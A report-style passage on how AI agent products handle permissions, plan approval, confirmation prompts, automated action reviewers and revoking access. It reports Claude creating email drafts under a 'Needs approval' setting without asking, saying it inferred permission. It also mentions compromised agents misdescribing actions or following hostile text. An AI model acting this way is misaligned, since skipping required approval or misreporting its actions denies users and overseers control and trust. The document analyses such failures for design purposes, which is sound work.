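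Users therefore need to know how the reviewer behaves and be able to change it. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, and users can replace it with their own unless their employer's policy takes precedence. Claude Code can display its reviewer's default rules, and users can add to them or describe which systems they trust. Claude Code users can also switch to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, and administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. If a chat product reviewed actions without telling its users, they would have none of these choices.

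People can also grant too much when they adjust the reviewer. By default, auto mode trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online copies of that project. An administrator tired of false alarms could add every system the company owns to the trusted list, much as programmers stopped the prompts by allowing every Python command.

OpenAI gives users a narrower way to overrule Codex's reviewer. After a denial, the user can pick the blocked action from a list and approve one retry of only that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again, with the user's approval as context, and can still block it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

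## Approving plans, confirming serious actions and taking access back

If software reviews most of an agent's individual actions, the user has more time for decisions that depend on what she wants. The lecturer can't easily judge whether a script is safe, but she knows whether she would pay $90 more to avoid a 6 a.m. flight. Besides setting the task's aim and limits, she should approve or reject the few actions that would cause serious problems for her or other people if she didn't want them.

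### Plans and single prompts

Besides asking about single actions, Claude Code can present a plan for the whole job, which the user approves or rejects before the work starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and suggests that people check plans more carefully.

The gap exists partly because a plan contains many actions, which gives the user more to object to. Suppose she would object to 3% of steps whether she saw them together or one at a time. If her objections are independent and one is enough for her to reject a plan, she would reject 26% of ten-step plans (1 − 0.97^10) and 39% of 16-step plans, without being any more careful with plans than with prompts.

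Users can also reject a plan to get it revised. A programmer may send one back because she wants the agent to reuse an existing file, then approve the next version. If users reject 39 of 100 plans but eventually approve one for every job, the 100 plans cover 61 jobs. The 39 rejections could come from 39 jobs with one rejection each, or from 13 jobs with three each. People may also ask for plans mostly on difficult jobs, where the agent's first idea is more likely to be wrong.

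Even so, users who ask for changes have evidently read at least part of the plan, whereas they could press "Allow" without reading anything. They also see the plan just after typing their request, before answering 50 prompts. To learn whether people notice danger in a plan, researchers would have to insert a harmful step, as Anthropic did when it showed 1,053 testers a single harmful command.

Controlled research only partly supports plan approval. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He and colleagues (2025) had 248 people use agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, in a simulated environment. They examined the effects of involving people in the planning, the execution, or both. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people too easily trusted plans that merely seemed plausible, so approving a plan can't replace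 every later check.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research prototype from 2025, lets the user edit the plan before the agent starts, and the agent asks for approval again before actions that may be irreversible. In one of Microsoft's tests, the agent completed 30.3% of tasks correctly alone and 51.9% when it could consult a language model that played the user and had extra information. Much of the gain presumably came from that information, so the test is weak evidence about whether real people would catch a bad step.

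A plan also protects the user only if software enforces it. Suppose the lecturer approves a plan to read the organisers' thread, buy a ticket for up to $400 and send the organisers her arrival time. If the agent can still do anything her grants allow, the plan is just an instruction that it may lose or ignore. The software could instead turn the plan into temporary permissions, much as Zhu and colleagues' system computes scopes from a plan, and ask her before the agent does anything outside it.

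Users may skip over a long plan. A list of 16 steps, 13 of them trivial, resembles the permission lists that Android users skipped before installing an app. The lecturer's plan should put the purchase and the email at the top and collapse the steps that only search or compare.

### Sorting actions by their stakes

An action is serious if the user can't undo it, if a mistake would cost her a lot, or if it affects other people. The table applies these tests to the lecturer's trip.

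| Action | Can she undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Who else it affects | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the flight to her calendar | Yes, in seconds | Very little | Nobody | Do it and record it |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | Yes, until the deadline | Little, if she notices in time | Hardly anyone | Cover it in the plan |
| Email the organisers her arrival time | No, but she can correct it | Some embarrassment | The organisers | Show her the text and ask |
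| Buy a non-refundable $340 ticket | No | $340 | Hardly anyone | Ask, with full details |
| Permanently delete old mail | No | Possibly years of records | People who may need those records | Make her do it herself |

Price alone would be a poor way to sort these actions. Booking a $900 room that she can cancel for free needs less protection than sending her dean a tactless email, which costs nothing.

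Designers can also make actions less serious. The agent can move mail to a bin that keeps it for 30 days, wait ten minutes before sending a message, or choose a refundable fare. An undo period requires no action from the user unless something goes wrong, though it helps only if she notices the problem in time.

If software asks users to confirm only serious actions, each prompt can take longer while the total time still falls. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month. Confirming every action at 10 seconds each would take the user about 2.8 hours. Confirming only the 20 most serious at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes, so those prompts can reasonably force her to look at the key detail. But any serious action the software fails to recognise will run without her approval.

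ChatGPT already sorts actions roughly this way. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Users can let ChatGPT carry out low-risk actions without asking, but OpenAI decides which actions count as low-risk.

Anthropic leaves more of the sorting to users of Cowork, its agent for working with files, websites and apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises them to switch to manual approval when a task involves sensitive accounts, an unfamiliar tool or mistakes that would be hard to undo. This is good advice, but people have to foresee when a task will become serious. The lecturer's task, for example, begins as a harmless search for flights and ends with a purchase.

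Software can also miss a serious action when the agent has two ways to perform it. Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file, but not when Claude deletes the file by clicking in an app on the user's screen. When Cowork approves actions automatically, it screens connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" only if the connector marks them as destructive, so a destructive tool can run unscreened if its developer forgets the label.

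### Approving a purchase and approving a login

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 so that dots could buy things for their users, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan or Apple's Face ID. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

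The face check is strong evidence that the account holder approved the purchase, because an agent controlled by an attacker can't supply her face. It is much weaker evidence that she read the total. People unlock their phones by looking at them many times a day and may learn to approve purchases just as automatically.

Wallet also applies the same check to a $4 coffee and a $340 flight, so approving small purchases could lead people to approve large ones out of habit. OpenAI expects users will eventually let agents make purchases without asking, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would remove the least useful checks, but keeping the face scan for anything above a limit would be safer than dropping it.

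Logging in to a website works differently. Since December 2, a dot has been able to sign in with a user's saved login after she approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so the user doesn't approve each visit. Jonniaux (2026), in *ChatGPT peut maintenant se connecter tout seul à vos comptes*, described a similar arrangement in September, after an update let OpenAI's agent remember sessions and return to accounts without asking again.

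A Wallet approval covers one purchase, while a login can give an agent access to everything the website offers a signed-in customer. On the airline's website, that might include the lecturer's passport number, her past trips and the button that cancels her flight. OpenAI adds checks after login. Xcelcor reports that dots are designed to ask before a payment or booking and to leave the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password, to the user. It is less clear how a dot would treat a cancellation, which can cost as much as a booking.

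As a result, a $12 purchase requires a face scan, while reading years of private messages on a website may require only an approval from last month. There is some justification for this, because asking at every visit would produce many prompts, and an unwanted purchase costs money immediately, while reading may do no harm. But a login could expire when its task ends. The lecturer would then approve the airline login once for the whole trip, and the dot would have to ask again next year.

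### What a good prompt contains

When a decision does reach the user, the prompt should give her enough information to make it. Suppose the organisers move the lecturer's talk from Friday to Saturday, and the agent wants to change her flight home. A poor prompt would read, "Travel agent wants to use update_booking. Allow?" She can't tell which booking would change or whether that would cost anything. The table shows a better version.

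| Part | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|
| Action | Change your flight home |
| Object | From Friday at 7 p.m. to Sunday at 10 a.m. |
| Recipient | The airline, which will receive your name and booking number |
| Amount | $85 on your saved card, making $425 of your $600 limit |
| Reason given by the agent | The organisers moved your talk to Saturday (open their message) |
| Can you undo it? | No. The fee is non-refundable, and the airline may sell your Friday seat |

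The buttons could be labeled "Pay $85 and change flight" and "Keep Friday flight", so that even someone who reads only the buttons learns the price and the result.

The software should take the action, object, recipient and amount shown in the prompt directly from the request it is about to send to the airline. If the model wrote them, a compromised agent could describe an $85 change while requesting an $850 one. The reason has to come from the model, so the prompt should label it as the agent's own account and link to the organisers' message. The airline would have to supply information about refunds. If it doesn't, the software should treat the change as irreversible.

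When an agent asks to run a command on a computer, the confirmation should state the command's effect. "Delete 214 files, including 9 with no backup" gives the user something to judge that a script's name doesn't. When the software can't work out the effect in advance, it would be better to run the script in a sandbox than to ask the user to guess.

ChatGPT's approval card includes some of this. It describes the app and the proposed action, and OpenAI tells users to check the account as well. But a button it may show, "Allow low-risk actions", approves the current action and also lets ChatGPT take future low-risk actions with the same account. The lecturer might press it to send one email and allow those future actions without meaning to. The button that approves the current action should approve only that action.

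No experiment has tested this exact set of six parts. Better content also can't help people who don't read it, and Anthropic's testers approved commands that were obviously dangerous. A six-part prompt would be tiresome for every calendar entry, which is another reason to use it only for serious actions.

### Settings that don't do what users expect

A clear prompt helps only if the agent shows it before acting. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. Where a product offered permissions, they connected a local folder or a test Gmail account, gave the agent tasks under each setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

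Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. In the browser's log, the request was marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

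An unsent draft does little harm, and someone who asks for a draft has arguably approved it already. But a user who selects "Needs approval" expects the software to ask her. She would have no reason to suspect that a model was making some of her decisions, and she could not switch off this hidden review without withdrawing the tool.

In Cowork, the researchers could not withdraw Claude's access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and kept theirs when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently end that access only through the operating system, if it allowed this, or by uninstalling the app.

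ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. A user who had carefully restricted the mail connection might not have realised that the browser bypassed those restrictions.

Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang (2026) found similar faults in 18 commercial web agents, which they examined in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the faults included coarse permissions, missing or deceptive ways to revoke access, and authority that was broader than what users approved as they went along. The problems in the five-product test were therefore probably not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

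Several of the products have changed since June.

| Product | In June 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Asked about every covered action | Up to four settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" |
| OpenAI's browsing agents | Agent mode had no permission settings | Dots, a newer product, can ask before opening each new website |
| Claude apps | A hidden review sometimes replaced the prompt | Automated review is the announced default in most apps on three plans |
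| Claude Cowork | No way to withdraw a folder | New tasks on individual plans run in the cloud and reach folders through the desktop app |

ChatGPT's settings are a clear improvement, because people can now let it read without letting it make changes. Anthropic's move is harder to judge. The company now tells users that a model reviews actions, but it didn't say in its announcement whether a tool set to "Needs approval" will always prompt them.

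The folder problem may be only partly solved. Anthropic says that since October 6, Claude has had access only to folders a user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. Closing the app therefore cuts cloud sessions off from every folder at once. But tasks that people had already started on their computers stay there, and the safety guide for Cowork doesn't explain how to disconnect a single folder.

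### Taking access back

OpenAI warns that changing an app's permission in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect the app or revoke its access to the account, though many people probably assume that tightening the settings does. If the lecturer switches her mailbox from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask", ChatGPT will ask more often, but the mailbox will stay connected.

Suppose she comes home from the conference and wants her dot to keep nothing from the trip. She would have to:

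- disconnect her mailbox in ChatGPT, and perhaps also remove ChatGPT from her mail service's own list of connected apps;
- disconnect 1Password in a different menu;
- clear the airline's cookies from the dot's browser, which signs it out of the website;
- turn off memory, which stops the dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories but doesn't delete what the dot already has.

According to Xcelcor, users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories, so she can't finish the job this way. She could delete the dot, but it may be handling other tasks for her. She granted the access in a few clicks over several days, but to withdraw it she has to remember what she granted and search through at least three menus. This falls far short of the GDPR's rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

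Researchers have paid little attention to the problem. Of the 21 proposed permission systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions, which is little use to someone whose agent works for a week without stopping. Two other systems learn rules from the user's answers but don't let her prevent or reverse that learning, so one careless "allow" could shape later decisions indefinitely.

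A single page listing everything the agent can reach would solve much of this. For each grant, it could show the account or folder, what the agent may do there, the task it was for, the date of its last use and the date it expires. One button would end a grant and another would end all the grants for a finished task. The page should also list any copied files that remain. Deleting a Cowork session, for instance, also deletes the copies of files that Claude fetched for it, but a user who only closes the app may not think of them.

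The agent's developer is probably best placed to build this page. Google can list the apps connected to a Google account, but it can't see the airline's cookies or a folder on the lecturer's computer. The developer's software handles all three. The page would still omit access that nobody granted on purpose, such as the forgotten token at PocketOS, unless the software also searched for stray credentials.

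### Keeping a record

Revoking access doesn't show users what the agent did with it. Dots now have an Activity view that lists current and past tasks, and users can open a task to see each step. Xcelcor recommends checking this view weekly.

A weekly review works for mistakes that can still be fixed a week later. If errors occur evenly through the week, the user finds them three and a half days later on average. That is soon enough to correct a calendar entry or recover a deleted message, but too late to cancel a fare with a 24-hour cancellation period. The software should therefore notify the user immediately of any action that can be undone only for a short time, and include the deadline.

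The record also has to come from the software that runs the tools. A model's own summary of its actions that week could leave out the most important one, either by mistake or because the model followed instructions in hostile text.

Constantin reports that each approval in Wallet creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, whereas an activity log shows what the agent did. The user shouldn't have to compare the two herself. If the lecturer approved a $340 ticket and the airline charged $380, the software could compare the amounts and send her one message about the extra $40.
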